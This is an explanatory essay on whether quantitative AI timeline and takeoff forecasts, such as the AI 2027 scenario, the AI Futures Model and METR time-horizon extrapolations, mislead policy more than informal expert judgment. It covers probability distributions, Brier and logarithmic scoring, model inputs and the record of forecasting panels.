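# When quantitative AI forecasts mislead policy more than informal judgment

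## What counts as a quantitative forecast, and what as informal judgment?

AI forecasting means estimating when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability and what will happen once it does. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a specific level, such as the ability to do a programmer's whole job. A takeoff forecast is an estimate of how fast AI will progress once it does much of the work of AI research. Both kinds now reach governments, often as dates with percentages attached. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), US Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the scenario, testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's blog.

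Suppose a minister must decide this year whether to fund an agency that would test advanced AI systems and take three years to set up. The minister's adviser has a date, 2029, from a research group's model. The adviser has also heard from a person with twenty years in the field, who looked at the same evidence and says "soon, perhaps." Should the date carry more weight because someone calculated it, or would the minister decide better without seeing it?

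### Numbers and models

People often confuse giving a number with having a model. A doctor may put a patient's chance of recovery at 80% without calculating anything, and the same is true of many percentages in debates about AI.

A model-based forecast is a number or date that a formula or simulation computes from stated inputs. The AI Futures Model is a simulation of this sort. Brendan Halstead, one of its makers, chose a set of inputs in August 2026, and the result was a 70% chance of an "automated coder" by January 2030, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, report. (They mean an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than give up AI for coding, and they assume that nobody slows the work down.)

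An elicited probability is one that a person or panel estimates from judgment rather than calculates with a model. For example, in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked experts about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, each with a $1 million prize. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one by 2040.

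Informal judgment is a forecast made in words, from experience or argument, without a probability. At the start of 2025, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said the company might be a year and a half away from solving a Millennium problem, a remark mentioned in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Hassabis gave a length of time but indicated how likely it was only with the word "might." A long causal argument in prose, however careful, is also informal if its author never puts a probability on the conclusion.

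"Quantitative forecast" covers both model-based forecasts and elicited probabilities, which mix in practice. Halstead thought the model's 70% was too confident and cut it to 60%, so the 60% is an elicited probability even though it started from a simulation result. Judgment also enters through the inputs. Kokotajlo wrote of his own, "I just made guesses about the parameters and then we calculated the results." So an official who hears that "the model gives 2029" may be hearing mainly the result of one person's opinions. The arithmetic is still useful because it combines that person's views on several separate matters into one answer that others can check.

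### What it takes to mislead

A wrong forecast misleads policy only if it leads to a worse decision than informal advice on the same evidence would have. Suppose a model's date was far too early, but an experienced adviser was saying "any day now" and the ministry would have wasted the same money on that advice. The model was wrong but did not mislead policy. Nobody observes the decision that the informal advice would have led to, so an evaluator has to reconstruct it from what informal advisers were saying at the time.

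An inaccurate forecast can be harmless because many decisions depend only on whether a probability is above some threshold. Suppose the testing agency is worth its cost if the chance of an automated coder by 2030 is above 20%. The model's output is 70%, while the best estimate the evidence supported was 40%. The error is large, but the minister should fund the agency on either figure. If the threshold were 50%, the same error would change the decision. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) describes a family of scores based on the same idea, in which all that matters about a forecast is whether it falls above or below the decision threshold.

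An accurate forecast can do harm if it answers a different question from the one a minister has in mind. In a Forecasting Research Institute interview, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster (someone with a record of highly accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments), gave a 2% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2027. His estimate was low mostly because of a prize rule. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, recognizes a solution only two years after publication, so a proof would have had to appear by the end of 2025.

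On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026). On Mayland's reading of the rules, his 2% forecast will still score almost perfectly. But an official who took it as a measure of how good AI would be at mathematics by 2027 would have been badly misled, and would have done better to listen to Hassabis. His remark nearly came true, since his year and a half ended in mid-2026, but one such remark is weak evidence for remarks in general, and the company that solved the problem was OpenAI, not DeepMind. The remark was also the biggest influence on Mayland's own forecast for 2030, which was 40%, about twice the panel's median.

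### One distribution, several dates

The full output of a timeline model is a probability distribution rather than a single date. It lists possible dates with a probability for each. Here is an invented example for the arrival of an AI milestone.

| Arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 25% | 25% |
| 2028 | 18% | 43% |
| 2029 | 12% | 55% |
| 2030 | 10% | 65% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% | 85% |
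| 2036–2045 | 10% | 95% |
| Later or never | 5% | 100% |

The mode, the single most likely year, is 2027, though there is a 75% chance that the milestone does not arrive that year. The median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%, falls in 2029. An 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, runs from 2027 to about 2040. All three summarize the table correctly, but a minister who saw only one would get a different impression depending on which it was.

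The median comes later than the mode here because the milestone can't arrive before today but may arrive decades from now, which gives the distribution a long right tail. The AI Futures Project modelers say their own forecasts also have such a tail because they expect computing power and the research workforce to grow more slowly further into the future, which spreads the uncertainty over more years.

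Journalists have mixed these summaries up. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project complains that the *Washington Post*, for one, compared the project's old most likely year with Kokotajlo's new median. By the project's record, in April 2025 Kokotajlo's median for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, and in January 2026 it was December 2030, a shift of about two and a half years. Anyone who starts from the 2027 in the scenario's title will see a shift a year longer.

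Several papers also used the date a model gives when the modelers set every input to its median. That date may not be the model's median date. For example, a forecast might have two consecutive, independent steps, each with a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten. The median for each step is one year, so the median inputs give a total of two years. But both steps take one year only 36% of the time, and the median total is eleven years.

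### Scoring a probability

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives 70% to each of ten events, about seven of them should occur. Ten events are only a rough check, because more than one time in five, a perfectly calibrated forecaster will see exactly five or exactly nine occur by chance. Calibration alone also doesn't make forecasts useful. A panelist who answers 50% to every question, on a set where half the events occur, is perfectly calibrated, but the answers are useless because they don't separate likely events from unlikely ones.

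The Brier score measures accuracy as well. It is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. Alexander (2026) recalls in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. The September proof made the outcome 1, so the gap is 0.95 and the score is 0.9025, close to the worst possible score of 1. But events with a 5% chance happen one time in twenty, so a single bad score can't prove that 5% was unreasonable.

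The score also depends on what the question counts as solving. The prizes were still unclaimed in December, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). If the question had been whether a prize would be awarded in 2026, and none was, the outcome would be 0 and the same 5% forecast would score 0.0025. Mayland warns that a loosely worded question can lead 100 people to forecast 100 different things.

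The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Lower is again better.

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, it doesn't | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | infinite | 0 |
| 2% | 0.960 | 0.0004 | 3.91 | 0.02 |
| 5% | 0.903 | 0.0025 | 3.00 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
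| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |

The logarithmic score penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. A forecaster who says 0% and is wrong gets an infinite logarithmic score, as *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules* (2025) points out, but a Brier score hardly worse than that of someone who said 2%. This matters for rare disasters. If one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 1% chance and another gives it 0.1%, and it happens, their Brier scores are 0.980 and 0.998, while their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) suggests the Brier score for cases where overconfidence is less dangerous. Published Brier scores are comparable only if they use the same scale. Brier's original version ran from 0 to 2, and *Classifier Calibration* (2021) notes that many people now halve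 it, as in the table above.

Under both scores, forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes an event has a 30% chance can expect a Brier score of 0.21 by saying so, and 0.25 by saying either 10% or 50%. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) describes ForecastBench, an index on which perfect foresight scores 100 and answering 50% to everything scores 50. The typical superforecaster scores 68.9 and an ordinary person 62.8. Harford explains that someone could also score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to each of a list of events that all then happened. Those forecasts would have a Brier score of about 0.097.

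The continuous ranked probability score evaluates a whole distribution over dates, in effect by adding up Brier scores for every possible cut-off date. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) lists it among the rules that reward honest forecasts. But no score helps much with a milestone that arrives once, because there is nothing to score until it arrives and only one event afterwards. Forecasters can build a record only on smaller, nearer questions, and it is uncertain whether skill on those carries over to the large ones.

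### The quarrel over numbers

Critics of quantitative forecasts object that a reader can't tell from a figure what it is based on. A 70% based on thousands of past cases looks the same as a 70% based on a few people's guesses about inputs. Readers also remember dates. *AI 2027* stressed the uncertainty of its forecast, but *The Guardian* and the *Daily Mirror* still implied, by the AI Futures Project's account, that the forecast of 2027 had been a confident one. Forecasters also revise their dates. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). A ministry that had drawn up a schedule around the earlier figure would have had to redo it. If it had been told only "soon, perhaps", it would have had no such schedule and would have known from the start how unsure the advice was.

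Defenders of numbers answer that vague words conceal more than figures do. "Soon, perhaps" fits a 10% chance and a 60% chance equally well, so two advisers can agree on the phrase and still disagree about what follows from it. *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (The News International, 2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, who left the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, as speaking of "a strong chance" that AI ends humanity unless its development slows. A colleague who backed his warnings said "greater than 10 percent" within a decade, according to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). Such gaps are easier to see when forecasters give numbers. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland built a model together, and in January 2026 their medians for the same milestone were four years apart. Murphy and colleagues could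 calculate that disagreement between experts made up about half of the variation in their panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the rest. Forecasts made only in adjectives can't be analysed this way or scored afterwards. A ministry could agree that "likely" means 55% to 80%, but an adviser who follows that rule is giving an elicited probability. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that specialists in politics and economics predicted barely better than chance, but Harford recounts that Tetlock first had to collect predictions from them that events could prove wrong.

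## How do AI timeline and takeoff models arrive at a date?

Most timeline models extend a measured trend until it reaches a level that the modelers count as the milestone. The modelers then adjust the result, because AI already helps with AI research and should help more as it improves. A different choice of trend, milestone level, extrapolation method or adjustment can move the date by years.

In a 2020 report on "biological anchors", the researcher Ajeya Cotra based a forecast on the trend in computing power. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train something like a human brain, and when a developer would have that much. The median date for AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution was 2050, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The models below mostly start from how well AI does at actual work.

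### Extending a trend

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gives AIs a set of tasks and times skilled people on the same tasks. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. If the horizon doubles at a steady pace, the forecast takes one line:

time to milestone = doubling time × log2(required horizon / present horizon)

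The logarithm is the number of doublings still to come. Suppose the best AI had a 3-hour horizon in April 2026, and a modeler decides that an AI could replace a company's programmers once its horizon reaches one work-year, or 2,000 hours. The horizon has to grow 667-fold, which is about 9.4 doublings. At 4 months per doubling, that takes about 38 months, until mid-2029. At 5.5 months per doubling, it takes about 52 months, until the summer of 2030.

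Daniel Kokotajlo has used both doubling times. According to the AI Futures Project, he cut his estimate from 5.5 months to 4 in April 2026, partly because METR had revised its measurements and partly because new models had kept up the fast recent pace. He also cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three work-years to one, because the new model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In the example above, requiring three work-years instead of one adds about 6 months with a 4-month doubling time.

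The doubling time depends on which stretch of history the modeler fits. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Those figures put the one-year milestone 42 to 65 months away. Fitting a longer stretch uses more data, but a recent one better reflects what companies do now. The recent pace may not last, however. *METR Time Horizons* (early 2026) attributed it to a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and expected growth to slow once that training took up a sizable share of computing budgets. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found a speed-up, beginning with the "reasoning" models of 2024, but mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers.

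The line also extends far beyond the data. Most of the tasks behind METR's original figures took people 8 hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, and a work-year is 250 times as long as an 8-hour task. Longer tasks cost more to build, and METR has to pay people to attempt them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities that matter most for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

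### What the shape of the curve does

A steady doubling time is an assumption too. For people, going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks seems a smaller step than going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks, so later doublings might come more easily to AI as well. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), written for the *AI 2027* scenario, represents this by making each doubling take 10% less time than the one before. It also allows for the opposite, with each doubling taking 10% longer. This table applies steady, shrinking and growing doubling times to the example, with a first doubling of 4 months.

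| Required horizon | Each doubling 10% longer | Steady | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 work-month (160 hours) | 29 months | 23 months | 18 months |
| 1 work-year | 58 months | 38 months | 25 months |
| 3 work-years | 74 months | 44 months | 27 months |
| 1,000 work-years | 213 months | 77 months | 35 months |

The last column barely rises because its doublings take 4 months, then 3.6, then 3.24, and so on, each 10% shorter than the last. This geometric series sums to 40 months, so a modeler who chooses this curve has put every milestone with a finite task horizon before the autumn of 2029. If each doubling were 5% shorter than the last, the limit would be 80 months.

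People disagree about whether a horizon can become infinite. Some argue that it should for an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length. But METR measures how often an AI succeeds, not whether it beats a person. Lifland and Jurkovic concede that if success rates keep falling as tasks get longer, as they do for people, the horizon stays finite. Lifland gave a 45% chance that doubling times shrink, 45% that they stay steady and 10% that they lengthen. A few years of data on short tasks can't improve those guesses much.

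### The AI 2027 forecast

Lifland and Jurkovic used two methods to forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. This is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading company does, 30 times faster and cheaply enough to run 30 copies for every human engineer.

The time-horizon method extends the formula above. It starts from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success in March 2025 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland's median for the required horizon was ten work-years, and Jurkovic's was six weeks. They added about 4 months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one month because companies have better models in-house than they have released. A simulation then draws each input at random from its range many times, and the spread of results is the forecast.

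With Lifland's medians and a constant doubling time, the formula and those two adjustments give mid-2031. According to the AI Futures Project, the simulation with the same medians gives September 2028, or January 2027 if each doubling takes less time than the last. Most of the difference comes from the simulation's assumption that AI will speed up AI research well before it can replace programmers.

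The benchmarks-and-gaps method starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, and the curve reaches about the level of the best humans in 2026. They then listed what such an AI would still lack and estimated how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress. Lifland's medians included 3 months for handling large codebases, 6 for working without automatic feedback and 5.5 for anything the two had overlooked. The medians for all the gaps add up to about 42 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for the forecasters they hired from the company FutureSearch.

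The model then shortens this estimate, because with AI's help, a month's worth of progress at the 2024 rate takes less than a month. Lifland expected a superhuman coder to make software progress 8.5 times as fast. The multiplier started at 1.1 and was meant to reach about 1.9 at the halfway point, but a coding error made it 3.1. The forecasters estimated that the error shifted the median date by about 9 months.

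Lifland revised both methods in May 2025. One change properly accounted for diminishing returns, meaning that each further advance in software takes more research than the last. That change alone made the time-horizon method's median date 13 months later. Together, the changes moved the median from August 2027 to February 2029, and hardly any of the shift came from new measurements of AI.

The scenario's date didn't come from either method. In AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. Kokotajlo's intuition was that AI was already good at most things except long tasks, and that companies mainly had to train it for those. The timeline and takeoff forecasts came later and mostly explained the team's reasoning, since changing the story's dates would have meant rewriting much of it. Kokotajlo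 would have given much the same year to an official who asked for informal advice.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced these forecasts with one simulation that covers both timelines and takeoff. Its central quantity is effective compute, the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of the software. The simulation has three stages.

- **Automating coding.** The modelers extend METR's trend to the horizon they think an automated coder needs. They allow for slower growth in computing power and staff, which delays the date, and for AI's help with research, which brings it forward.
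- **Automating research taste.** Research taste is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. This stage ends with the superhuman AI researcher, at which point a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.
- **The intelligence explosion.** AI now does all the research, and the simulation follows how fast it improves itself, up to superintelligence.

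The same feedback loop runs through all three stages. Better AI does more of the coding and picks better experiments, so software improves faster, and better software makes better AI. The company's limited computing power for experiments and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas both hold the loop back.

How much faster coding speeds up research depends on how well one kind of work can substitute for another. METR (2026) worked through a simple version of this calculation in a July note on researchers at Anthropic. If coding takes up half of researchers' time and AI makes it 8 times faster, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Under this formula, called Cobb-Douglas, extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. If every project instead needs code and other work in fixed proportions, the same 8-fold gain makes research only about 1.8 times faster,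 and even instant coding would at most double its speed.

Takeoff depends on whether the feedback loop between better AI software and faster AI research strengthens or weakens as it runs. To isolate this question, Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, hold computing power constant and let AI's research labor grow with software quality. If software improves faster than ideas get harder to find, each doubling of software quality takes less time than the last; otherwise, progress slows.

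The arithmetic is the same as for time horizons. In the *AI 2027* takeoff forecast, each doubling of the research speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. If the first took 6 months, ten would take about 19 months. In the median case of the new model, each doubling would take 1.2 times as long as the last if only research taste improved. If the first again took 6 months, ten would take 13 years. The actual simulation runs faster because computing power also grows. With Lifland's inputs, improving taste alone makes each doubling shorter than the last in 38% of runs. A minister who asks how long the state would have to react after AI takes over AI research could therefore be given an answer of months or many years based on the same model.

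The new model also gave later dates for the superhuman coder. With every input set to Lifland's median, it gave December 2031, compared with January 2027 in the old time-horizon model. About two years of the five-year difference came from a smaller effect of AI on research in the early stages. The rest came from counting the computing power that experiments need, slower projected growth in computing power and staff, and updated inputs. Only about 0.6 years came from measured horizons growing more slowly than Lifland had expected.

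Lifland and Kokotajlo each weighed the model's output against their own judgment. Lifland moved his median for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model. Kokotajlo felt that the automated coder couldn't be more than five years away, but he kept the median the model gave with his inputs because he thought his intuition was probably wrong.

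### A model with eight parameters

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. In February 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR built one with 8 in about 15 hours and described it in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. Kwa dropped the time horizon altogether, because one parameter of the larger model, which sets how much easier or harder each doubling gets, could move its automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The simpler model has two equations:

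S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

In the upper equation, S is the efficiency of AI software and S′ is how fast it grows. L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power, and f is the share of research work that AI can do. Dividing L by 1 − f represents people concentrating on whatever AI can't do yet. They get twice as much done when AI can do half the work, and ten times as much when it can do 90%. The exponents α and ζ set how much labor and computing power contribute, and a higher β means ideas get harder to find more quickly.

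The lower equation describes an S-shaped curve. The automated share passes 50% when effective compute, C × S, reaches the level E, and it approaches but never reaches 100%. The parameter v sets how steeply the curve climbs. Kwa's range for v implies that effective compute must grow between 4.5-fold and 67-fold to take automation from 50% to 73%. That would take 7 to 20 months at the growth rates Kwa assumed for early 2026, about 13-fold a year.

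In the median run, AI can do 99% of the work by 2032. Kwa concluded that the larger model's results hold up when the model is greatly simplified. This is some reason to trust the equations, but less reason to trust the inputs, which Kwa describes as educated guesses taken from other timeline models and from asking around. The simpler model is also of little use for predicting takeoff, because it doesn't treat research taste separately. Kwa doubts that anyone can test the simpler model on past data, since AI did very little AI research before 2025.

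### Measured, fitted and judged inputs

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that data supports only some of its inputs and that the rest are intuitive guesses. It helps to distinguish measured inputs from those fitted to measurements and those based on a modeler's judgment.

| Input | Type | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Present time horizon | Measured | METR's tests of released models |
| Doubling time | Fitted, then judged | Past horizons, with the modeler choosing how to weigh old and new |
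| Date that AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench | Fitted, then judged | An S-shaped curve through past scores, with the ceiling assumed |
| Horizon an automated coder needs | Judged | Opinions about what programmers' work involves |
| Whether doublings get shorter | Judged | Mostly argument |
| Future computing power and staff | Judged | Recent growth, plus a guess at when it slows |
| How fast research taste improves | Judged | AI's past progress through the human range on other measures |

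An input fitted to data may be no more reliable than one chosen by judgment. Cotra assumed that software would improve by 30% a year, an estimate based mainly on one paper about image recognition. The true figure was about 200%, according to a retrospective by the writer Scott Alexander, quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*.

A forecast with a wide range can still be useful. Lifland's 80% interval for the required horizon in *AI 2027* ran from one month to 1,200 years of work, but the formula uses only the logarithm of that horizon. In the steady-doubling example, AI reaches a one-month horizon in 23 months and a 1,200-year horizon in 78 months. If an expert had said only that AI would need "a much longer horizon than it has today," a listener could not have worked out either figure.

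### A new anchor in August 2026

By August 2026 the modelers no longer wanted to rely on time horizons alone. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives two main reasons. Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree strongly about whether each doubling takes less time than the last, which can lead to vastly different dates. Kokotajlo had pointed out in December 2025 that, because of how METR fits its curve, a model that gets strictly better at some tasks can end up with a shorter measured horizon.

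The modelers prefer to extrapolate coding uplift instead, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolate uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

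Uplift has a clearer link to the milestone, but it is harder to measure. Kokotajlo's figure of 2 was a compromise between a METR study that found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low, and a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4. An uplift of 1.2 would move the date to about May 2029, and 4 would move it to September 2027. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's post raised the more basic objection that an automated coder has to work without human programmers, and speeding them up, however much, doesn't show that AI could do that.

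The other new anchor is revenue. The leading company's annual revenue had grown about 10-fold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The modelers extended that relationship, assumed it would weaken, and guessed how much revenue a company would have when it first built an automated coder. Each author then chose weights for uplift, revenue and time horizon, with most of the weight on uplift, and the model combined the three sets of results. The modelers added the time it takes to retrain an AI before it can benefit from better software, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

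All three anchors gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident. But the same person had chosen the inputs for all three. The authors acknowledge that they may have subconsciously leaned towards their existing views, although they tried not to look at results while choosing. The final medians in August suggest how much the date depends on who uses the model. Using the same model, Kokotajlo put the automated coder in November 2027, Brendan Halstead in January 2029 and Lifland in January 2030.

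### The November 2026 update

In an assessment of AI progress at Anthropic published on November 5, 2026, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converted these figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

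The team responded by setting several quick extrapolations beside the full model. This time the milestone was the superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | Date for the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Staff's own reports of their speed-up, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
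| Research speed-up per point of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
| A small takeoff model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, filtered to match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The team left the model's equations and input ranges unchanged but kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by the amount METR's report implied. These runs tend to have unusual inputs. In the median run, AI already had the research taste of a typical human researcher in September 2026. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 moved the date later because it excluded many of the fastest runs.

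Filtering is a reasonable way to use new evidence if the equations are right, but it can't add a cause that the model leaves out. Lifland and colleagues investigated why the model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that extra computing power for experiments probably explains some of the acceleration. Tadepalli also points out that METR's report covers only AI research. The report offers no evidence that an AI that excels at research would soon match top experts in everything else. The model assumes that this would only take more AI research.

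A variant of the model shows how much that can matter. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a LessWrong forum post, separates skill at making small experiments work at full scale from skill at judging whether a measured gain is worth anything in practice. The improvement rates it uses for these skills are judgments. If both skills improve as quickly as taste does in the AI Futures Model, AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks in June 2027. If the second improves at a sixth of that rate, the date is February 2029.

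The final forecast in November was that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slowed development. It also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would arrive before 2028. The forecasters chose these probabilities by judgment, not with a formula, after looking at all the results in the table and deciding how far to trust each one.

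## Have models predicted AI progress better than informal judgment?

Psychologists have compared formulas with expert judgment since the 1950s, and the formulas have usually predicted as well or better. The record on AI is much shorter. On questions about the next year or two, extending a recent trend has generally done at least as well as a panel's judgment. Forecasts of the events whose timing matters most to governments, such as AI automating its own research, can't be checked yet because those events haven't happened.

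### Formulas and experts in other fields

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons of clinicians and formulas predicting the same outcome, such as whether a patient would recover or a parolee would reoffend. The clinicians weighed the evidence mentally, while the formulas combined it with fixed weights. In one typical study, counselors predicted students' college grades after interviewing them and reading their files, and the formula used only high school rank and a test score. In all but one comparison, the formula was roughly as accurate as the people or more so.

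William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies of medical and psychological predictions in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000). Formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. They did substantially better in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, and experts did substantially better in only 6–16%. Experienced experts did no better against the formulas than inexperienced ones.

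Philip Tetlock extended the comparison to world affairs. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected about 28,000 predictions from 284 experts over roughly two decades. Many questions had three possible answers: something would stay the same, increase or decrease. The experts did hardly better than someone who gave each answer one chance in three. Simple rules that extended recent trends were more accurate than the experts, and statistical models were much more accurate. Events that the experts called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time.

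Tetlock's experts gave probabilities, so the comparison with formulas was between two kinds of quantitative forecast. Nobody scored what the same experts would have written in a memo. The research suggests that formulas predict better than unaided judgment, but it doesn't show that numerical judgments are better than verbal ones.

The formulas also had advantages that AI timeline models lack. Researchers could fit them to past cases with known outcomes and then apply them to more cases of the same kind. There are no past cases of an automated coder, so modelers have to guess many of the inputs, relying on the same sort of experts that the models are meant to outdo. A formula can also fail when conditions change. Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who learns that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula.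 AI forecasters faced a milder version of this problem in 2024, when companies introduced "reasoning" models and progress sped up.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are a poor fit for extreme risks, because feedback on accuracy is slow and there are few good short-term stand-ins for the outcome. Informal advisers lack that feedback too, so long experience in a field teaches them less about forecasting.

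### What panels predicted

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity for 169 experts and superforecasters. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by 2025. Four of the outcomes concerned AI. Three were scores on tests of competition mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading comprehension (QuALITY). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025.

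| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad question, the Brier scores were 0.95 for superforecasters and 0.84 for experts, both very poor. The logarithmic scores, 3.8 and 2.5, show more clearly how much worse the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast was.

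Experts were more optimistic than superforecasters, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Superforecasters expected green hydrogen to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts in that field expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. A government therefore can't conclude from the AI results that specialists who expect fast progress in their own field are usually right.

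The typical individual forecaster also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. A no-change rule can do well on such questions and still be useless for AI, where it would have predicted no progress. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but still didn't beat trend extrapolation.

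The institute's newer panel, LEAP, has also struggled to keep up with AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports panelists' estimates, made in April and May 2026, of the longest task AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. This exceeded the public's forecast and nearly reached the other two, with more than seven months left in the year.

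Forecasts from the formula for extending time horizons would have depended on the doubling time used. At the long-run pace of 210 days, a horizon of 1.5 hours in April grows to 3.5 hours by the end of December, almost exactly what the panel expected. At the 2025 pace of 135 days, it grows to 5.6 hours. The formula was more accurate than the panel only if the forecaster correctly judged which past period to use.

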